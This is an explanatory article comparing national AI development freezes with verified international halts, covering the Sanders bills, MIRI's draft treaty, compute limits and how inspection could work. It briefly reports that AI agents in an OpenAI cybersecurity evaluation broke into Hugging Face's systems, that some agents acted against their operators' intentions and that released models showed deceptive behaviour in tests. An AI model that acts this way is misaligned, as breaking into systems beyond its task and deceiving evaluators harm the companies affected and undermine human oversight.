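# National and International Moratoria on AI Development: What Verification Changes

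## What a moratorium on AI development is, and whom it binds

A moratorium on AI development is a temporary stop, by law or by agreement, to building more capable AI systems. The proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and most would let people keep using existing systems. Supporters mainly fear that later systems could escape human control, though many also cite misuse, war and the concentration of power. A common objection is that a stop achieves little if a rival continues development.

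The strength of that objection depends on whom the moratorium binds and who can check it. In a national freeze, one country stops development by its own law, which binds only the people, firms and facilities within its legal reach. In a verified international halt, the states able to build frontier AI agree to stop and agree on how to check one another. Verification here means gathering and judging evidence of whether a party keeps its commitments. For now, the states that matter most are the United States and China, where the leading developers work.

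### The points at which a freeze can act

Building a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, housed in data centres. Developers first use them for training, an automated process that works through enormous amounts of data to set the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Further rounds of post-training improve the model at particular tasks and shape its conduct. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. Meanwhile, researchers look for algorithms and data that get more ability out of the same hardware. The size of a training run is usually given as the number of arithmetic steps it involves, called floating-point operations (FLOP), and "compute" is the general word for the chips, data centres and electricity behind it. In an autumn 2026 interview with Nautilus, William Fithian, a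 statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, said that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips.

A government can step in at any of these stages, the earliest of which is chip manufacturing. One Dutch company makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print advanced chips, and one German company makes their precision optics, so a handful of governments could cut off the supply. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) sketch a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for a halt. They point out that rival states could each easily confirm that no new cutting-edge chips were being made. But existing chips would keep working, and the forecasts they cite had the stock growing tenfold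 in two years, so this kind of moratorium would achieve less the later it began.

A moratorium can also apply to data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill not yet passed into law, would stop their construction and upgrading. It would not stop anyone from training a new model in an existing data centre, so it would limit future growth more than it would halt development.

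A limit on training itself is more direct. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty under which members would forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP and would approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. For comparison, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

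A limit on training alone would weaken over time, because research keeps reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which that compute falls by a factor of three each year. Suppose the largest permitted run is 10^24 FLOP. After *t* years on that trend, a developer could match the ability it produced with 10^24 / 3^*t* FLOP. That falls to 10^22 after about 4.2 years, when the run would be too small to need approval. This calculation extends a past average, and progress would presumably slow if large experiments stopped. Progress could also jump, since by one estimate the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. Many designs for a halt therefore restrict some research as well as training, which obviously limits scientific freedom.

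Proposals mostly leave inference unrestricted. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines a regime modelled on the MIRI draft, would permit inference on existing systems on the ground that they are not catastrophically dangerous. That could change. Once a model can do AI research by itself, running it is a way of developing AI, and a ban on training no longer covers all development. Inspection also gets harder. Inference needs relatively few chips, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes, so inspectors would have to monitor virtually all the relevant clusters to be highly confident that nobody was using a model for forbidden research.

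### Six design choices

National and international moratoria can apply at the same stage and still differ in almost every other way. The table shows the usual form of each.

| Design choice | National freeze | Verified international halt |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | People, firms and facilities within one country's legal reach | Member states, and through their laws the firms under them |
| What it stops | Whatever the law names: building data centres, training large models, or both | Training above an agreed size, usually with some research |
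| How others observe compliance | Domestic inspectors and auditors report to the home government | Members receive evidence about each other: chip counts, audits, inspections |
| How it treats non-members | Foreign developers stay free, though export controls can deny them chips | Members press outsiders to join, withhold chips and may impose sanctions |
| What follows a breach | Penalties under domestic law, up to prison | Diplomatic pressure, sanctions, possibly action to disrupt the project |
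| How it ends | The legislature lifts it, or a condition in the law is met | A date arrives, members agree that conditions are met, or a member withdraws |

The contrast in the first row is smaller than it looks. A treaty binds states, and a state has to pass its own law to bind its firms. Every member of an international halt would therefore also need something like a national freeze, and the treaty would add the other members' promises to halt.

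A parliament can forbid any AI development it can define. Negotiators who need to satisfy a suspicious counterpart tend to prefer limits on things that another country can count. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, favour compute limits for this reason, while conceding that compute is an indirect proxy for danger. A limit on what systems can do, such as copying themselves without help, would target the danger more directly, but nobody has yet specified such abilities in a way that a determined developer could not game.

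For the third row, the Sanders bill gives the Secretary of Energy power to issue subpoenas, put written questions and conduct inspections. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a verified pause in a scenario of a future US–China agreement, in which each side declares its compute, inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres, and training happens only in audited clusters. The techniques overlap a good deal, but under the agreement the other country sees the results.

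National and international moratoria both use export controls to put pressure on countries outside them. The Sanders bill would forbid sending computing hardware for AI use to any country without comparable laws, which would give those countries a reason to adopt them. A coalition that included both the United States and China could apply more pressure, because fewer rivals would remain to supply the countries that refused to join.

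National and international moratoria differ most in how breaches can be punished. A country can prosecute its own citizens. A second bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 would carry penalties of up to 20 years in prison, according to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026). No court can jail a state, so international agreements have to rely on other pressures. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, unless engineers first build hardware that lets each member switch off the others' chips. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and allow escalation to other ways of disrupting a forbidden project.

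How a moratorium would end has received less attention than other aspects of its design. The data-centre bill has no expiry date. Its moratorium would end only once Congress had passed laws on safety review, workers' share of the gains and the effects of data centres, and had expressly ended the moratorium in one of them. For an international halt, Finke distinguishes terminating the agreement from relaxing it, which could mean raising the compute limit in steps. A fixed end date is easy to verify but is a poor guide to whether the danger has passed, while progress in safety research is a better guide but harder to verify. Finke's compromise is a five-year term during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the members cannot agree on them by then, they may extend the halt by two years or end it. A member could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances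 with four months' notice, a figure based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. Under the MIRI proposal, the halt would have no set end date and might have to last for decades.

### National does not mean unverified

Both national and international freezes can either rely on trust or include inspections. People often argue as if national freezes had to rely on trust and inspections came only with international ones.

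A freeze could apply to the United States alone. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, includes a simple version. The government would make AI companies spend all their compute on serving outside customers, leaving none for training. Auditors with access much like an employee's would check that the declared customer work was real, and whistleblowers could report what the auditors missed. These checks could be very thorough, and might catch violations that an international inspectorate, working under negotiated limits, would not.

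Domestic checks on American firms would not give China evidence of a halt. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare verification with a tax audit. The treasury learns from an audit whether a firm has paid, but a foreign government learns nothing unless the treasury shares the file, and even then it has to trust the treasury. Chinese officials would likewise have to take the American government's word that American firms had stopped. They could also suspect that the American government was running a secret project of its own, which an audit of private companies would not reach. According to the AI Futures Project, software checks may be enough for a company, which is unlikely to tamper physically with its own data centres, but states have more ways to cheat, so verification between them requires sturdier hardware.

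Domestic inspection becomes evidence for a rival when the rival has access of its own. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a proposal to put American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's frontier companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages, code and records of chip use. In principle, a country could open its own freeze to foreign inspectors in this way without a treaty. Its rival would then know that the country had stopped development, but would still be free to continue its own.

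States can also agree to a halt that nobody checks. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has well over a hundred members but no inspectorate, and Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, later admitted to a violation. An AI agreement of this type would be fully international in law, but its members would have no better evidence of each other's compliance than if each had declared a national freeze separately.

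A moratorium's scope, national or international, determines who has promised to stop, while its verification determines who can know whether they have. The American debate mostly compares a national freeze checked only domestically with an international halt under mutual inspection. Because these options differ in both scope and verification, supporting inspection does not necessarily mean waiting for a treaty. An argument for a treaty is still weak if it leaves out inspection.

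### How the demand grew

The modern campaign began with an open letter in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the request did not cover AI research in general or products already on the market. The request was voluntary, but the signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include every key actor. They also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The letter did not specify who would verify the pause.

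More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but the laboratories did not pause. Max Tegmark, who organised it, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected them to, and he blamed a "race to the bottom" among executives. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) argued that any country could and should pause at once, the United States above all. But it concluded that a lasting pause needed a treaty, because no country would risk its competitive position for long unless others did the same. The field is still divided over this conclusion.

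In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a second appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability across most domains, until two conditions hold: broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The 2023 appeal sought a six-month pause on the next generation of models, whereas this one targets a far more capable kind of system and replaces the fixed term with conditions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The lack of an end date supports his view, but a prohibition that lifts when its conditions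 are met is still temporary in form. The main difficulty is that the text does not specify who would judge whether they have been met. The organisers' own poll found that 64% of Americans agreed that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement on its safety, though this figure warrants caution because a campaign group commissioned it. The Statement also leaves open whether one country or many should enact the prohibition.

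In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part. The attack and other incidents in which agents acted against their operators' intentions prompted warnings from people in the industry, and in September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for AI development to slow down.

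In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They asked for the means to slow down, which is a smaller request than a halt. The September bill goes further. It would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States, pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, and direct the government to seek international agreements covering other countries, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office.

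## The case for a national freeze first

Senator Bernie Sanders has put two bills before Congress that would halt part of American AI development without waiting for any other country. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act of March 2026 would stop the growth of computing capacity, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026 would stop work on the most advanced models. Supporters want the United States to go first because most frontier AI comes from there. Critics reply that the work would continue in China or move abroad.

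### The data-centre bill

The March bill is S. 4214 in the U.S. Senate and H.R. 9442 in the House. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called it a "reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). Its ban on construction and upgrading would start the day it became law, so work on half-built sites would stop. Operators presumably could not replace old chips with faster ones either, though the text does not define upgrading.

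A site would count as an AI data centre if it developed or ran AI models "at scale", another undefined phrase. It would also count, whatever it computed, if its power capacity exceeded 20 megawatts and it either used liquid cooling on its hardware or could supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. An inspector can check these physical criteria without learning anything about the software. But they are somewhat too broad, since a supercomputer built for climate research could also meet them.

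Enforcement looks weak. The bill contains no fines or prison terms of its own. The Secretary of Energy could investigate and could make future permits depend on compliance, but this would matter mainly to companies that hoped to build again. The Secretary would also publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre, covering its energy and water use, emissions, noise, wages and jobs. The reports would not have to include the number of chips or the models trained. A foreign government could use the electricity figures to estimate a site's capacity, but not to tell whether American firms had slowed down.

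The conditions for ending the moratorium go well beyond safety. Besides passing laws on safety review and workers' share of the gains, Congress would have to ensure that new data centres did not raise consumers' electricity bills or harm the climate, received no subsidies, created union jobs and had the consent of the communities around them. Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* reports that the sponsors say they want to buy time for strong federal safeguards, and a costly freeze would certainly press Congress to write some. But the freeze could also continue for years after Congress had settled the rules for dangerous models, because it could not agree on labour standards or utility rates.

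The export clause relies on the same list. Only countries with comparable laws could receive semiconductors, or products containing them, for AI data centres or for training and running models at scale. The ban would also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country. Hardly any government could meet the standard at first, including the United States, which has not passed the laws in question. In practice the clause would begin as a near-total ban on exporting AI hardware, to allies as well as to China.

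A ban of that breadth could lead other countries to switch suppliers instead of passing similar laws. Its reach is also uncertain, because American firms design most of the leading AI chips but factories in Taiwan make them. US export law already covers some foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, and the effect of the new ban would depend heavily on how far officials extended that principle.

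In the bill's findings, Sanders lists industry leaders who have called for "reasonable pauses", including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The findings also record that both men attached the condition that other countries slow down as well, but the bill has no such condition.

### The superintelligence bill

Sanders introduced the September bill as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The September bill would permanently ban superintelligence based on what a system can do and temporarily pause "advanced AI" based on how much computation went into training it.

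The bill as introduced defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or one capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* had a wider definition when Sanders and Casar announced it three weeks earlier. It included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A general-purpose model already on sale might arguably have met that definition. The narrower wording makes an accidental ban on existing products less likely, but it gives a developer more room to argue that its newest system isn't covered.

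The sponsors also want the law to apply before a system reaches that line. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. By contrast, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), which draws on the sponsors' section-by-section summary, presents self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. The difference matters because researchers have already observed deceptive behaviour in tests of released models, so a strict ban could reach products that people use every day.

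The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations. Counting both kinds prevents a developer from escaping the limit by switching to a different form of arithmetic. Fithian estimates that GPT-6 Astra needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10^19. They would cross the threshold in about three days and reach about 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly fifty times the threshold, in five months. Any new frontier model trained in the usual way would therefore fall under the pause.

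Even so, the threshold is ten times the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and a model trained with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 would fall below the threshold. The limit would also weaken as algorithms improve. If the trend that Scher and colleagues cite continues, in about two years a training run of 10^24 operations could match what a run of 10^25 achieves now. The secretary of the new department would adjust the threshold each year, and would have to keep lowering it to hold the permitted level of ability steady. A secretary who raised it to please the industry could undo much of the pause.

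The Standard describes a pause during which developers could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. People could keep using existing products. But developers also use fine-tuning to fix faults in a model's behavior, so the pause would block some safety work unless the law made an exception.

Stan reports that the pause would end once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before deployment. How long the pause lasted would depend much on the President, who nominates the head of a cabinet department and influences its rules, whereas Congress would decide the length of the freeze under the data-centre bill. A President could end the pause quickly with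 weak rules or prolong it by leaving posts empty. Neither bill makes the end of its freeze conditional on what China does.

The September bill's penalties are far harsher than anything in the March bill. Certain company decision-makers, and individuals acting outside a company, could face up to 20 years in prison for recklessly breaking the law, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit assets and intellectual property. Other offenders could be banned from the industry for ten years. In a release reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

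However, the September bill would do less abroad than the March one. The new department would work with the State Department towards agreements banning superintelligence, and American policy would favour coordination with allies and measures such as export controls. The sponsors' summary describes no automatic export ban, so an administration would have to decide whether to tighten the existing rules on chip exports.

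Neither bill has come close to passing. S. 4214 had no cosponsors about a month after its introduction, according to Legisletter's *S. 4214* (2026). Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that both versions of the superintelligence bill were still in committee after the November 2026 midterms, in which Democrats won both chambers. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped introduce the House version, wants a pause and a ban at the top of her party's agenda from the first day.

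All of these bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Any that passed would go to President Trump, whose Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. The new majorities make hearings and votes more likely, but a federal freeze before the next presidential election still looks improbable.

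### Why supporters would start at home

American law can reach most of the activity that supporters of a freeze want to stop. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that the United States hosted about 75% of the computing power in its sample of large AI clusters, and China about 15%. The sample ended in March 2025 and covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, so the shares are approximate. They also reflect where the machines are located, and the users renting them may be elsewhere. Still, a law that applied only to facilities on American soil would probably stop most of the world's frontier training.

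An American freeze would be quite different from one in a small country, which would leave the global danger almost unchanged. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all American, and much of the race their executives complain about is with one another. No company can safely drop out by itself, but a federal law would stop all of them at once, without needing other countries to agree. Developers elsewhere could continue, but they would start from further behind, and the time gained would depend on how fast they caught up.

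Sanders bases his argument on the industry's own admissions. He told reporters in September that if company leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. The sponsors also think the companies contradict themselves by saying they want to slow down while investing hundreds of billions of dollars in going faster. Casar rejects voluntary commitments because, he argues, no other industry gets to set its safety limits by its own tolerance for risk.

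Some people inside the companies agree. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems team, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself, endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Scholz thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course. Anyone who believes that will accept large economic or strategic losses for even a modest delay. The endorsements show that some informed people hold this view, but not how common it is among their colleagues.

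Supporters can also argue that the domestic work is unavoidable, since even a treaty would need an American law to carry it out. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have the definitions, charters and inspectors in place before negotiations finished. American diplomats could then offer a working system instead of a promise that Congress might refuse to implement. But a country that has already stopped development has less to offer in exchange for a rival's agreement to stop.

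In June 2026 an order from the US government led Anthropic to suspend models, and no other country had to consent. This is good evidence that the government can make an American frontier developer withdraw a product, but much weaker evidence that it could enforce a ban on training. The order concerned deployment, which is much easier to police than development. Customers notice at once when a model is withdrawn, while a training run can continue inside a data centre with no outward sign.

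### What the polls measure

Public opinion favours restrictions, but pollsters have mostly asked about something other than a national freeze. The Los Angeles Times reports a poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center and the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute in which 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. That concern helps a bill against data centres but has little to do with superintelligence.

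Votes on actual proposals followed the same pattern. About 45 measures on data centres appeared on local ballots in November 2026, and about 33 restrictive ones passed, according to a count that Landes cites. Voters were mainly concerned with electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. Someone who votes against a data centre near home may be content to see it built in another state.

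The poll behind the Statement on Superintelligence is more relevant, but it did not measure support for a freeze by one country. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security think tank, about four in five Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. A similar share thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

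Many people evidently hold both views, and they would have to choose between them if China ignored a freeze. None of these figures measures support for a freeze under that condition. Both bills would impose such a freeze, so neither the sponsors nor their opponents can yet claim that the public is on their side.

### Where the work went after earlier freezes

Critics of a national freeze often conflate two effects. One is continuation, in which rivals keep doing what they were already doing, such as Chinese developers training their own models. The other is displacement, in which the forbidden activity moves to a place that still allows it, as would happen if an American company shifted a training run to the Persian Gulf. Earlier freezes provide some evidence about displacement, most of it from data centres.

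Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, largely because of their demand for electricity and land, and resumed in 2022 under a tight quota. Over the same period, the industry grew quickly in Johor, the Malaysian state just across the strait. Capacity there rose from about ten megawatts in 2021 to more than a thousand by 2024, including sites under construction or planned. Some of this was surely displacement, because operators could serve Singapore from a few kilometres away. But Johor also had cheap land and power, and its capacity grew fastest after the moratorium had ended, when demand for AI was rising everywhere. The freeze probably hastened and enlarged a shift that lower costs alone would have encouraged.

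In Dublin the restriction came from the grid operator, EirGrid, which from about 2021 largely stopped offering new connections to data centres in the area. Developers looked for sites elsewhere, and several turned to the gas network to generate their own electricity. Sites that already had contracts kept expanding, and data centres' share of Ireland's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024. Much of the change was therefore in the source of the power, and the freeze on new connections still allowed years of growth under existing contracts. S. 4214 would be stricter, since it would also halt upgrades and unfinished construction.

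Amsterdam and the neighbouring municipality of Haarlemmermeer froze new data centres in July 2019 and replaced the freeze about a year later with limits on where and how much companies could build. Large technology companies had already been pursuing sites in more rural parts of the Netherlands for years before the freeze, because those areas had space for very large campuses. The freeze was short and many projects had already been approved, so it probably pushed little construction elsewhere.

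The closest precedent for a pause on dangerous research is the US government's pause on funding for "gain-of-function" experiments. In October 2014 it stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health later exempted ten of them. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review process.

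Critics have claimed that the pause pushed such research to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, which received American money through a grant to the EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit. But the grant began earlier in 2014, before the pause, so the pause cannot have caused the collaboration. The NIH later judged that the work fell outside the pause, and people still dispute that judgement. If it was wrong, officials drew or applied the definition badly, which is a different failure from pushing research abroad. The pause also covered only federal funding, so privately funded and foreign laboratories could continue such research.

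Displacement is a serious risk for AI training, which is more mobile than most of what data centres do. A website benefits from servers near its users, but a training run can take place wherever there are chips and power. Singapore had no means of keeping servers out of Johor, whereas the United States has considerable influence over the supply of advanced chips. The export clause in S. 4214 would use that influence to stop companies from rebuilding their clusters abroad, although chips already overseas would keep running. The superintelligence bill has no automatic export ban, so companies could rebuild abroad until an administration acted. Strict export controls would therefore make a national freeze considerably harder to escape.

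### The charge of surrender

Export controls do less to answer the objection that dominates the American debate. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, and Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute, argue that an American freeze would amount to surrender to China. This objection applies even if no company relocates, because China has its own developers, data centres and growing chip industry, and no act of Congress binds them. If Chinese developers continued while American laboratories stood still, they would eventually take the lead and gain whatever military and economic power advanced AI confers. The freeze would not improve safety either, because developers over whom American voters have no influence would still build the dangerous system.

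President Trump gave the strongest version of this premise when he told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins," Roll Call reports. If that were true, even a small chance of losing the lead would be intolerable. But the premise assumes that the winner can control what it has built, which the sponsors doubt. Someone who thinks that superintelligence would escape any owner's control would expect the same outcome whether China or the United States built it first, with no benefit to either country.

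Sanders also has a more conventional reply. He concedes that avoiding the most dangerous forms of AI would ultimately require cooperation with China, and he points out that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev despite his hostility to communism. The example shows that bitter rivals can agree, but not that one of them should stop first. The United States had deployed new intermediate-range missiles in Europe before the two leaders signed their 1987 treaty on such weapons, which bound both sides and provided for inspections.

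The reply is therefore an argument for a treaty, and the sponsors still need a separate reason to freeze before one exists. Their best reason is that American companies might build an uncontrollable system within a few years, in which case a delay now is worth having even if China uses it to close part of the gap. The freeze is much less useful if that danger is more distant, or if Chinese developers would catch up within months and keep going.

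Some politicians and campaigners who share the sponsors' fears have hesitated to back a national freeze first. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse their ban. He had earlier called for Trump and Xi Jinping to reach an enforceable and verifiable deal. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, also responded to the bill's release by calling for an agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards".

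## The case for a verified international halt

The inspections and safety standards Khanna wants would leave the United States and China free to keep building more capable systems. Other people want both countries to stop frontier development together and let each other verify that they have stopped. They argue that a superintelligence outside human control would endanger people everywhere, whichever country built it, so a stop in one country would not remove the danger. They add that governments afraid of falling behind will stop only if they can see that their rivals have stopped too.

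Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but other countries didn't, the next developer would probably reach the same level within a couple of years. These are rough figures from a 2025 comparison of models by country, and nobody knows how far that level is from superintelligence.

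The argument is strongest when the fear is loss of control over AI. A country worried mainly about unemployment could protect some of its workers with a domestic freeze, even if China kept developing AI. Scher and colleagues hope that people with such worries will also support a halt, and they may, but they have less reason to insist that it be international.

The case for a halt also depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome once AI outperforms people at every task. These are opinions about something that has never happened, so they could be far too high or far too low. But governments already take strict precautions against much smaller risks, such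 as those in the nuclear industry.

Verification matters because a government's decision to stop AI development can depend on how sure it is that its rival has stopped. Suppose that, compared with continuing, stopping would gain the government *b* if its rival had also stopped and lose it *l* if its rival had not. It should then stop only if it thinks the probability that its rival has stopped is greater than *l*/(*b* + *l*). If the loss would be nine times the gain, it has to be more than 90% sure. Washington and Beijing do not trust each other that much, but inspectors might give them the confidence they need. For a government that would rather win the AI race than join a halt, *b* is negative. It would not stop even if inspectors confirmed that its rival had, unless it also expected its rival to catch it cheating and resume development.

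### The MIRI draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the most fully drafted design in November 2025. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, so the draft presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond the limits it sets without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

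The draft caps new models at 10^24 FLOP of training and further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP. Without the lower cap, a company could keep improving its best current model. For any permitted run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer would hand over its code and data in advance and could use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, so each country could veto any sizeable training run in the other. Few companies would like showing their code to inspectors from a rival state, who could not take data away but could remember ideas they saw.

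These rules would achieve little if a developer could train in a secret warehouse, so the draft would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and together perform at most 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. At full speed, they would need two years to reach 10^24 operations but only about a week to pass 10^22, so a small hidden cluster could still run some of the experiments that inspectors would want to see.

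Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Scher and colleagues reject a voluntary register because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Inspectors would also have to establish what the registered chips were doing. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, has its own version of the treaty. Article VII of that version would require operators to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

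The research restrictions are the most controversial part. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they support it here because steady gains in efficiency would erode any limit on compute, and because someone might find an approach to AI that needs so few chips that counting them would no longer help. They would ban work on more capable general-purpose AI and on anything that undermines verification, such as training spread across many small sites, but allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

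One estimate puts the number of people with the skills for the forbidden research in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence. Inspectors could also look for unfamiliar methods in the training runs they approved, since a new algorithm would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research. Monitoring research seems the weakest of the checks, because a government could hide a small team, which could work on theory without a large cluster. AI systems also do a growing share of AI research, so the number of skilled people is a less reliable guide each year to how much research is possible.

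An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would run the treaty. A technical body under it would maintain the limits. In an emergency, such as a sudden advance in algorithms, the body's director could tighten them immediately for up to thirty days without the council's approval. Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, would not have to join as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement similar to the one under which Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

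Only members could own or operate AI chips, or the factories that make them, on a scale that might lead to superintelligence. Members would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out, and would offer countries that joined both security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If an outside country went ahead anyway, members would use the same escalating measures as they would against a member that cheated.

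Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* uses the NPT as evidence against an international halt. Five countries had recognised nuclear arsenals when the treaty took effect, and four more have acquired the bomb since. The article credits American security guarantees, more than the treaty, with keeping the number low. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the four exceptions, but these weaken their case more than they would weaken the case for most arms agreements, because they argue that a single superintelligence is enough for disaster. A halt with as few exceptions as the NPT would therefore not be enough to prevent one.

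However, an outsider would find AI chips much harder to make than a nuclear bomb. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), one company, TSMC, dominates the advanced packaging that frontier chips need, only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they use, and nobody can currently build a secret factory for such chips. A country without its own chip industry would depend on whatever it had bought or smuggled before the treaty began.

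Scher and colleagues propose that the treaty could begin with measures to build confidence and transparency, then expand in stages to the full set of limits. Arms control has usually developed this way, and they acknowledge that no government is ready for the full treaty. But delay would make verification harder, because inspectors would also have to monitor inference once catastrophically dangerous models existed.

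Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the halt would also have drawbacks: lost benefits from better AI, the end of the American lead, leaked secrets, and losses for industry and investors. Supporters reply that people would keep the AI they already have. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* makes this point and adds that today's models could still transform science and medicine. Talk of a slowdown pushed Nvidia's shares down 3% and Intel's down 6% in one day, but Joel Brookhart, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, expected no "material slowdown" in the companies' growth, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026).

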